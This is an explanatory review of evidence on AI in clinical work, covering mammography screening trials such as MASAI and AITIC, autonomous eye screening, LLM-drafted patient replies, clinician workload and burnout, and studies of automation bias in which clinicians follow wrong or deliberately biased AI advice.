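European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. Double reading also takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, tested whether software could select the women who need a second reader.

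The software, Transpara, gives each exam a risk score from 1 to 10, and its developers calibrated the scale so that each score covers about a tenth of exams. In the AI group, one radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. These readers saw every exam's score, and the software marked suspicious areas on exams that scored 8 or higher. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI. The AI group's workflow was semiautomated because a radiologist made the decision on every exam.

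If one exam in ten scores 10, then 1,000 exams need

900 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 1,100 readings,

compared with 2,000 under double reading, a reduction of 45%. The trial came very close to this. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, which had almost the same number of women. That is a reduction of 44.2%. Per 1,000 women, the figures are 1,155 and 2,075, both a little higher than in the calculation, probably because the trial also counted readings at consensus meetings, where two radiologists reassess difficult cases.

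The MASAI trial counted readings, not minutes, so the saving in time could be smaller if AI makes each reading slower. Radiologists in the AI group first read each exam without the AI's marks, then looked again with the marks if there were any. However, each reading would have to take about 80% longer to cancel the saving. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which readings took about the same time with or without AI (146 and 149 seconds). AI that only helps a radiologist read therefore seems to save little time, and the saving in MASAI came from removing the second reading.

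Removing it did not reduce the number of cancers found. Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The false-positive rate was practically the same. The software may have helped by directing attention to suspicious areas, and the readers also had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

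MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial used this measure because finding more cancers at screening doesn't show that a programme misses fewer, as some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. In the final results for 105,934 women, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

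The trial was designed to show noninferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI method passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", reports that there were 12% fewer interval cancers in the trial, 82 compared with 93. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase.

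The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Adding the cancers found at screening to the interval cancers gives

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without it,

and chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain comes from the 76 additional cancers detected, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the others would probably have turned up at the next screening round, and some may be cases of overdiagnosis, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up can't separate these.

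The result comes from one reading centre with 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced. The trial allowed only those with more than two years of experience to read alone, so a programme with many new readers might have trouble staffing the single readings. Lund University says many Swedish regions have started to introduce the method. ScienceBlog mentions other randomised trials in Norway, Australia and the UK, which should show whether the result holds elsewhere.

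### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

The Spanish AITIC trial went further with the same generation of the software. It fully automated the reading of low-risk exams, classifying those with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading, and semiautomated the rest, which two radiologists read with AI support. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), radiologist workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 among 31,301 women.

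OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts behind these figures. The software classified 19,917 exams as low risk, which left 11,384 for double reading, or 22,768 readings instead of 62,602. Calibration alone would suggest that 70% of exams score 1 to 7, but in Córdoba 64% did. A hospital that plans its staffing around the 70% figure could end up with too few readers.

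AITIC was a paired trial, in which the researchers applied both strategies to each woman's exam. This design needs fewer participants, because each woman serves as her own control, and it shows which cancers each strategy found. Of the 252 cancers detected, 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by standard double reading. Eleven of those 24 were in exams that the software had classified as low risk. Radiologists read the exams with the other 13 cancers under the AI strategy but did not recall the women.

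Double reading all 19,917 unread exams would take 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers found. Standard double reading of the whole population took 316 readings per cancer. Whether 3,600 is too many is for the programme to decide, and a single reader might have found most of the 11 with half the readings.

The true number of missed cancers may be higher. Every woman in AITIC also had a standard double reading, so the study could not show how many interval cancers would appear if a programme relied on the AI strategy alone. MASAI could measure this for its own method because each woman received only one kind of reading, but it needed more than 100,000 participants and two years of follow-up. MASAI's result does not cover unread exams, since a radiologist looked at every mammogram. In routine use, a programme without human readers for low-risk exams would need another way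 to detect missed cancers.

The increase in detection and the saving in work also came from different parts of the Spanish strategy. All 228 cancers it found were in exams that two radiologists had read with AI support, while the saving came from leaving the other, low-risk exams unread. A programme could keep the AI support and still have someone read the low-risk exams, but it would save less work.

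### More recalls

AITIC's AI strategy recalled more women for further tests (5.5% compared with 4.8%), a relative increase of 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The increase was well above the 5% noninferiority margin, so the strategy failed this test. Allegretto wrote in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate had achieved noninferiority, but according to the trial's abstract, it had not.

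About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. That share and the number of cancers imply that the AI strategy recalled roughly 220 more women. It found 30 more cancers, so about 190 of the additional recalls were false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes an earlier simulation with more promising results. Software cleared the normal exams, radiologists read those with moderate risk, and women with the most suspicious exams were recalled without a reading. Workload fell by 62.6%, almost the same as in AITIC, but false positives fell by 25.1%. The software rules differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A retrospective simulation also can't show how radiologists will react when they know that every exam they read has a raised score.

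Extra recalls create work that isn't included in a count of readings. For every 1,000 women, AITIC saved 1,273 readings and added about seven recalls, or roughly 180 readings per extra recall. If a reading takes one minute, a recall would have to use about three hours of radiologist time to cancel out the time saved. Most recalls probably use far less, so radiologists would still save time. But the recalled women also need imaging and sometimes a biopsy, which take other staff's time, and most of these women will worry about a cancer they don't have.

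False alarms can add work even when the woman isn't recalled. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany, suspicion by either of the two readers leads to a consensus conference with at least three people. AITIC's standard strategy had exactly two readings per woman, which suggests that its count leaves out discussions of disputed cases. Its 63.6% reduction therefore isn't fully comparable with MASAI's 44.2%, which includes consensus readings.

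The results also varied with the type of image. On ordinary digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. On digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines many X-ray images into a layered view of the breast, detection and recalls hardly changed, while workload fell by 65.5%. Nine of the 11 cancers in unread exams were in the tomosynthesis group, although that group was smaller. A programme that uses tomosynthesis might therefore miss more cancers among the unread exams than one that uses ordinary mammograms.

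### Countries with one reader

Both trials measured their savings against two readers per exam, but in the United States one radiologist reads each mammogram (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*). The table shows how the same rules would affect double and single reading, assuming each risk score covers a tenth of exams and ignoring consensus meetings.

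| Rule | Readings per 1,000 exams | Compared with two readers | Compared with one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every exam | 2,000 | No change | 100% more |
| One reader for every exam | 1,000 | 50% less | No change |
| MASAI: one reader for scores 1–9, two for 10 | 1,100 | 45% less | 10% more |
| AITIC: none for 1–7, two for 8–10 | 600 | 70% less | 40% less |
| None for 1–7, one for 8–10 | 300 | 85% less | 70% less |

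MASAI's rule would increase an American clinic's reading work by 10%, because the clinic has no second reading to remove. The clinic might still accept the extra work to find more cancers. Software that replaces one of two readers, as AuntMinnie describes in its report on the ScreenTrustCAD trial, also depends on double reading to save work safely. In a clinic with one reader, it would leave no human looking at the exam.

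To save reading work, a single-reader clinic would have to leave some exams unread or make each reading faster. Neither trial tested the option in the last row of the table. AITIC's detection rate depended on two radiologists reading every exam with a raised score, and a single reader would probably find fewer of the cancers in those exams. Louis and colleagues add that American programmes use tomosynthesis and screen women every year. AITIC's tomosynthesis results are therefore the more relevant ones for the United States, though they come from a programme that screened women every two years.

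### Autonomous results in an overloaded clinic

Removing the human reader can have a larger effect where a specialist would otherwise examine every patient. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested this at an eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and far more patients than they could see. They randomised 105 clinic days and gave eligible patients with diabetes an AI eye exam on all of them. On the 51 intervention days, patients whose result showed no referable eye disease could leave without seeing a specialist, while the others saw one. On the 54 control days, all of the patients saw a specialist.

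The main outcome, the number of diabetes patients whose visits the clinic completed per specialist hour, was 1.59 on intervention days and 1.14 on control days, a gain of 40%. Of the 494 participants on intervention days, 331 finished their visit with the AI result alone, and other diabetes patients took the freed places. For all patients, with or without diabetes, the rate was 4.05 an hour on intervention days and 3.36 on control days.

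The specialists saw 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both intervention days (858 patients in 763 hours) and control days (920 in 819 hours). The whole gain for diabetes patients came from people the specialists never saw. All three specialists agreed that the software saved time in their clinics, but the clinic used that time for other patients. Participants who still needed a specialist after the AI exam also had more complicated conditions, with an average complexity score of 2.80 compared with 1.06 on control days. A hospital that automates its easy cases may therefore treat more people while its specialists work just as many hours on harder cases.

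False positives matter less in this clinic than in Singapore. The software's specificity was 84.0% against human graders, so it flagged many healthy patients, but those patients would have seen the specialist even without the software. In Singapore, technicians had already been screening out healthy patients, so a false positive added a consultation.

The gain also depended on having patients waiting to be seen. A clinic with booked appointments would have to open new slots before it could see more patients, and one with few people waiting might finish early instead. The trial took place in a single health system, and the team included staff of Digital Diagnostics, which sells autonomous retinal software. The software covered only diabetic eye disease in patients with no symptoms or earlier diagnosis of it.

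## Why can decision support outside screening add work?

In screening, software saves work when a programme no longer requires a person to read certain images. On a ward or in a clinic, there is usually no such task to remove. A doctor who sees a risk score still has to examine the patient, look at the test results and decide on treatment. She also has to read the score and, if it conflicts with her own view, find out why.

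Decision support outside screening can add what Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls verification work. When a tool flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, the clinician often has to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether she agrees, even if she had already reached the same conclusion. Without the tool, she would have made that judgment in her head. Fully automated software produces the score without her input, but a careful clinician still checks it before acting on it, and the hospital may want her response in writing.

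Poor connections between systems add to the work. *Clinical Decision Support and Implications for the Clinician Burnout Crisis* (2020), a review of 89 articles, describes clinicians who had to do the same work twice, once to satisfy an alert and again to place the order. In Ghana, clinicians complained that a tool for detecting pregnancy complications added up to 30 minutes to an antenatal visit. The review also describes a case in which software reduced both workload and frustration by automatically recording the vital signs a tool needed, which people had been recording by hand.

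### The time balance

For a single task, the balance is

time saved = preparation time saved − extra time spent reading, checking and correcting.

Drafted replies to patient messages are a good test of whether decision support adds work because researchers can time how long clinicians take to reply with and without a draft. A patient writes to the hospital through its online portal, a language model drafts an answer, and the clinician either edits the draft or writes a reply from scratch. This is semiautomated because a clinician must approve each reply before it goes to the patient.

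*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4, released in 2023, wrote the drafts. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but they usually discarded nearly all of its wording.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Seconds before starting | Seconds writing | Total seconds |
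|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, less than 10% match with final text | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Draft, at least 10% match with final text | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

The draft saved almost no time even when the clinician made real use of it. It cut writing time by 14 seconds but added 19 seconds of reading, a net increase of 5 seconds, while the total time fell by 4 seconds. These figures are medians, which don't have to add up, and the difference in total time could easily be chance (p = 0.69).

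If a useful draft saves 4 seconds and a discarded one adds 14, clinicians would have to go on to use 78% of the drafts they start from to avoid losing time overall, and they used 43%. This estimate is rough because the time differences are small and clinicians may have discarded drafts mostly on the harder messages.

The study also has no baseline without drafts. The screen showed the draft beside the patient's message even when the clinician chose a blank page, so the 157 seconds may include time spent looking at it. But replies based on a useful draft were longer (54 words compared with 34), so drafts may have helped clinicians write fuller answers, a benefit that reply times don't measure.

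Larger studies also found little or no time saved. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies, in which access to drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made replies longer. HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024) reports that clinicians in a Stanford pilot used 20% of the drafts, with no change in their reading, writing or reply times. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, however, reports a 7% improvement in response times. It covers more than 55,000 messages, with drafts again used about 20% of the time.

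*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the pilots with real patients, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all the drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. A more recent Dartmouth-led analysis of over 146,000 primary care conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work (Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026)). A better model should reduce the time clinicians spend correcting drafts, but it can't do much about the time they spend reading them, unless they read less carefully and let more errors through.

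Drafted radiology reports probably save less work, relative to the work they add, than drafted messages do. To check a drafted report, a radiologist has to look at the images, which means repeating most of the task, so the draft saves her little more than some dictation. If she reads the images first and then compares her findings with the draft, the comparison is extra work.

Little direct evidence exists on the effort involved. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that measured workload or burnout with established questionnaires, and none tested drafted radiology reports. The closest is a German study of software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. Reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, at least for complex cases, while the radiologists' workload ratings did not change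 significantly.

### When the work feels easier but takes as long

Work can also feel easier even when it takes just as long. In the Stanford pilot, clinicians' average score on a task-load questionnaire fell from 61.3 to 47.3, although they spent as long on messages as before. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians answered the survey both before and after, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that having a draft may reduce the mental effort of starting a reply, but they didn't measure this.

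*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) measured clinicians' time and effort with and without AICare, a tool for kidney specialists and obstetricians. AICare uses a patient's record to show how the predicted risk has changed from visit to visit and which factors contribute most. A language model adds a written recommendation. Sixteen clinicians in China each assessed ten cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same data. The kidney specialists estimated the risk of death within a year, and the obstetricians the risk of preterm birth. After each set of five, the clinicians rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. Valid timings exist for only 12 of the 16 clinicians.

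| Clinicians | NASA-TLX with AICare | NASA-TLX without | Seconds per case with AICare | Seconds per case without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (7 rated, 3 timed) | 45.7 | 51.5 | 75 | 111 |
| Senior (9 rated, 9 timed) | 38.4 | 44.4 | 132 | 114 |
| All (16 rated, 12 timed) | 41.6 | 47.5 | 118 | 113 |

The overall fall in felt effort was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the difference in time was not. Felt effort fell by about six points on average among both junior and senior clinicians, so the study is not good evidence that juniors benefit more. Zhu and colleagues do describe the relief as particularly pronounced among juniors, but they base this on the fall being significant only in that group.

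The timings suggest that seniors and juniors used the tool differently, although neither group's change in time was significant and only three juniors had valid recordings. Seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors. Zhu and colleagues interpret this to mean that seniors were testing the software's reasoning, which takes time, while juniors used its summary to organise their own assessment.

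Some of the relief may have come from the interactive graphs rather than the predictions. The static summary had neither, so the study can't separate their effects. The clinicians also worked in a quiet office and didn't have to document their response to the tool, so the study left out much of the verification work that Modi describes. Their confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5, but accuracy, which the researchers could assess for only eight clinicians, did not improve significantly. Work can feel easier, lowering the NASA-TLX score, either because a tool has organised the information well or because the clinician has stopped checking it.

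Results for other decision support are mixed across the three studies Gong and colleagues found. In a simulation of massive blood transfusion, clinicians rated their workload at 57.1 with a decision support tool and 64.5 with paper. In another simulation, a tool for paediatricians called PedsGuide roughly halved mental demand. But when a children's emergency department introduced an alert for sepsis, workload rose from 43 to 57. The simulated tools probably helped with a task the clinicians already had to do, whereas the sepsis alert gave them something new to respond to. Three studies of such different tools aren't enough to establish that this explains the mixed results, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

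Researchers can also miss time savings by timing only part of the work. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied an ambient scribe in 14 American emergency departments. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Clinicians spent practically the same time editing notes with and without the scribe. However, the researchers started timing after the first draft existed, so they didn't count the time clinicians spent composing notes themselves, which a scribe is supposed to save. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe, so it may well have saved time overall.

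In the same study, clinicians' ratings of their workload fell by 40 points on a 100-point scale. Of 329 clinicians, 25 answered the survey before the change and 15 afterwards, and the two groups were mostly different people. So few answers are weak evidence of how workload changed for the rest.

### Burnout

Burnout is exhaustion and detachment from work that builds up over months, so a tool that makes one task easier doesn't necessarily reduce it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of ambient scribes, which are a useful comparison because they take over a task clinicians already had to do, although they aren't strictly decision support.

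Gong and colleagues combined three before-and-after studies with 502 clinicians and found that the odds of burnout fell by about half with a scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new hospital would probably lie, runs from 0.06 to 3.82, so the odds there could fall sharply or nearly quadruple. Much of the evidence comes from volunteers who adopted the scribes early, and without a control group, researchers can't rule out other causes of a fall in burnout, such as a quieter season.

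The most reliable result comes from a trial that randomised 238 physicians to the scribe Nabla, the scribe DAX Copilot, or their usual way of writing notes. Work exhaustion fell by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 4. Both scribes reduced perceived task load, but only Nabla significantly reduced documentation time, by 9.5%.

None of the three decision support studies in the review measured burnout, so it's unclear whether risk scores and recommendations affect it. Modi writes that studies of AI documentation and decision support tools found higher burnout scores after hospitals introduced them, but the scribe studies in the meta-analysis found the opposite. An increase in burnout is more plausible for tools that add alerts and paperwork than for those that write notes. Clinicians may also end the day just as tired if the hospital fills any time saved with more patients, as the eye clinic in Bangladesh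 did.

### Monitoring software that acts by itself

Software that carries out tasks by itself could remove more work than a risk score can. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, held between November 2025 and February 2026. They expected such software to reduce documentation, scheduling and coordination. They also expected to spend more time monitoring it, checking its entries, finding errors and stepping in when it couldn't handle a case. The study calls this "second-order workload", the work of supervising a task instead of doing it.

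Their main reason for checking was that they expected to remain responsible. One physician mentioned still having to deal with the patient if something went wrong. Nurses similarly said that patients would bring their complaints to the staff, not to the software. Some participants saw the move towards supervision as a change in their role more than a loss of autonomy, and several hoped for more time with patients.

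One nurse worried about never being fully "done", because the software would keep running after she finished her tasks. The time balance above leaves out this ongoing attention, since it counts only the work on each task. Suppose software handles 20 referrals in an eight-hour shift and saves a nurse three minutes on each, but she spends one minute checking each one. She gains 40 minutes. If she also spends five minutes every hour looking at what the software is doing, she loses the whole gain.

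These are expectations rather than measurements. The participants volunteered, and many of their answers concerned software they had never used. They thought the amount of checking would depend on how reliable and predictable the software was, which seems right. A nurse who rarely finds an error will probably check less often, but may then miss the remaining errors.

### Does the workflow matter more than the algorithm?

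Modi argues that AI decision support is primarily a problem of organisational design. The tools Modi discusses have regulatory approval and run inside established record systems but still create extra work, which Modi attributes mainly to how hospitals integrate them. Before introducing a tool, a hospital should map the existing workflow and remove low-value tasks. It should also decide who has the final say and let clinicians override the software without additional paperwork.

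An approved tool can still raise too many false alarms to save anyone time. In the earlier sepsis example, most of the time spent checking flags went on false alarms. A hospital could give the checking to someone else or make it quicker, but a more specific algorithm would produce fewer false alarms to check.

In the research that Modi cites, adding AI to unchanged processes is associated with a heavier burden on clinicians. But hospitals that redesign their workflows may also have more staff, better managers or better software, which could explain the difference. A convincing test would introduce the same algorithm with and without a redesign, and a more accurate algorithm in the old workflow.

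Some evidence supports a weaker claim, that the same software can help in one setting and not in another. All the specialties in the Dutch study used the same model with the same instructions, but oncologists started from the draft in 21% of replies and orthopaedic surgeons in 100%. The messages probably differed between specialties, and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues recommend writing separate instructions for each specialty, which would change the software.

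A single change often affects both the specificity of an alert and the workflow around it. *Clinical Decision Support and Implications for the Clinician Burnout Crisis* describes a hospital that stopped alerting pharmacists to a patient's low potassium if someone had already ordered a replacement. Doctors no longer got calls about results they had already dealt with, and they accepted 88% of the remaining alerts.

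The MASAI trial, which saved work by dropping most second readings, is better evidence for redesign than any ward study. But the programme could drop them only because the risk scores were good enough to select the women who still needed two readers. A ward could try something similar by having nurses take fewer routine measurements from patients whom a tool rates as low risk. That would be unsafe if the tool were unreliable, however well the hospital planned the change.

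## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Automation bias lowers d, the share of the software's errors that a reviewing clinician catches, because a clinician can correct the software only if she is willing to disagree with it.

Researchers measure automation bias mainly by counting negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, or by measuring how far accuracy falls when the advice is wrong. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, considers negative consultations the clearer measure, because a clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice may have had that answer in mind before seeing the advice.

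How far accuracy falls with wrong advice also depends on the comparison. Suppose clinicians are right on 75% of cases alone, 85% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 points from what they achieve alone. Without an unassisted group, researchers can measure only the 25-point gap between right and wrong advice, which includes the 10-point benefit of right advice.

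### When it is reasonable to follow the tool

Even a sensible clinician will follow some wrong advice if the tool is usually right. Suppose a clinician working alone is right on 80% of 1,000 cases, the tool is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Invented figures | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right when alone | 720 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong when alone | 180 | 20 |

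If the clinician always adopted the tool's answer, she would turn 80 right answers into wrong ones (negative consultations) and 180 wrong answers into right ones. Negative consultations would make up 8% of her cases, but her total errors would fall from 200 to 100. An 8% rate therefore doesn't by itself show that she relies on the tool too much. It would be a stronger sign of bias if she had the information to recognise an error and didn't use it.

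The same rate also doesn't show how often the tool could have misled her. If she followed the tool in only 20 of those 80 cases, negative consultations would be 2% of all cases but 25% of the cases in which it could have misled her. Studies often report only the percentage of all cases.

Anchoring is a related effect in which a figure that someone has seen pulls her own estimate towards it. Researchers often measure it with

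weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the software's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 30%, she has moved halfway towards the software's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. She has combined the two figures without giving up her own judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice.

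Anchoring can still produce a negative consultation. If the true share is 20% and a genetic test needs at least 25%, the pathologist's compromise has moved her estimate from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side. A shift from 10% to 20% would have been just as large, but a study that counts only threshold crossings would not record it as an error.

It's also unclear how much of clinicians' tendency to follow wrong advice is specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

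### What the older studies found

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is the best-known review of the subject. Goddard's thesis details the evidence from 74 studies, including 30 from healthcare and 26 from aviation, where researchers first described the problem. Few of the studies were designed to test how wrong advice affects decisions, and the healthcare studies rarely reported how often the software was right.

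Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments that compared wrong advice with no advice. Participants made the wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions (54%) with wrong advice and on 172 of 407 (42%) without advice. Wrong advice therefore raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This is a difference of about 12 percentage points, or one additional wrong decision for every eight or nine pieces of wrong advice. Most of the wrong decisions made with wrong advice would have happened anyway, because the tasks were hard.

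Three of the four experiments used computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In one, 17 of 56 residents who saw a wrong reading recommended urgent treatment to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw no reading.

In four other studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after using the tool in 6% to 11% of cases. In at least two of these studies, more answers improved than worsened. In one, clinicians corrected a wrong diagnosis in 12% of cases and abandoned a right one in 6%. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of answers went from right to wrong. None of the four studies had a control group for these changes, so clinicians might have changed some answers on a second look without any tool.

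### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

More experienced physicians may be better at recognising wrong advice, and in several of the studies Goddard reviewed they relied on the software less. But inexperienced users gained the most from decision support overall, so a hospital that withheld it from them might do more harm than good. Experience with a particular tool can have the opposite effect from clinical experience. In one study, people who were used to a system monitored it less well.

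Goddard suggests that trusting software more than its reliability warrants may be the strongest cause of overreliance. Clinicians seem to weigh their trust in the software against confidence in their own judgment. In an experiment on skin lesions, for instance, physicians were more likely to accept the software's advice when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. Nobody can know how much to trust the software without knowing how often it is wrong, and most of these studies didn't report that.

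Evidence is mixed on whether heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on software to save effort. One study in the review found that harder cases made people inspect the data more closely. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found no effect of task complexity or interruptions in a simulated prescribing task.

The difficulty of checking a result may matter more than how busy the clinician is. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, though many researchers had expected it mainly when people had several tasks at once. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis may mean working through the whole case again.

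### Mammograms with deliberately wrong scores

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest effects. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

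| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct on all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send healthy women for further tests.

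The software's suggestions alone were right on 28 of the 40 mammograms (70%). The very experienced radiologists were about as accurate, and the other two groups were less accurate. Readers in every group gave a wrong rating on about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. They sometimes disagreed with the software, but their disagreements did little to improve on its accuracy.

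Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI, so it is unknown how many of the 12 mammograms the same readers would have rated correctly on their own. The fall of 37 to 60 points therefore does not measure the harm done by wrong advice. Sánchez adds that a system wrong on 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists of all levels are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but it gives a poor estimate of how many errors to expect in a screening programme.

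### Biased models and their explanations

An experiment that also measured how clinicians performed without AI found a smaller effect. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, two years before their study of deferral. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with an explanation and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanation was a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

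Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models with a deliberate bias. One of these, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's account, by Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the results:

| What the clinician saw | Change from unassisted accuracy of about 73% |
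|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

Explanations did not help clinicians recover from the biased model's effect, even when the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap over part of a lung or a rib shows which area the model used, but the clinician still has to work out whether there was a good reason to use it.

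Without explanations, biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, about four times the 2.9 points that ordinary advice added. At those rates, such a tool would reduce overall accuracy if the bias affected more than about a fifth of its patients (0.8 × 2.9 ≈ 0.2 × 11.3). A hospital's average accuracy could therefore look acceptable while its patients over 80 received worse diagnoses than they would have without the software.

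Sánchez describes another reason explanations can fail. Many are approximations that a second method computes after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise trust without making it easier to tell a right output from a wrong one. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites work in which model cards, which describe a model's training data and known biases, reduced automation bias. It also cites studies that found no effect.

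### Faulty advice from language models

Clinicians may find a wrong diagnosis harder to resist when a language model writes a full argument for it than when they see only a score. This is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that tested it directly. A related randomised trial included 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult a model's unaltered suggestions on six written cases. The researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases.

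Physicians in the second group reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to ignore the model. The course did not prevent this effect, but it may have reduced it. The trial could not test this because it included no untrained physicians.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with similar results. Wrong AI recommendations made the 223 participating healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without AI, while right ones greatly increased their chance of a correct decision. This pattern is consistent with people using the advice without being able to tell how good it was.

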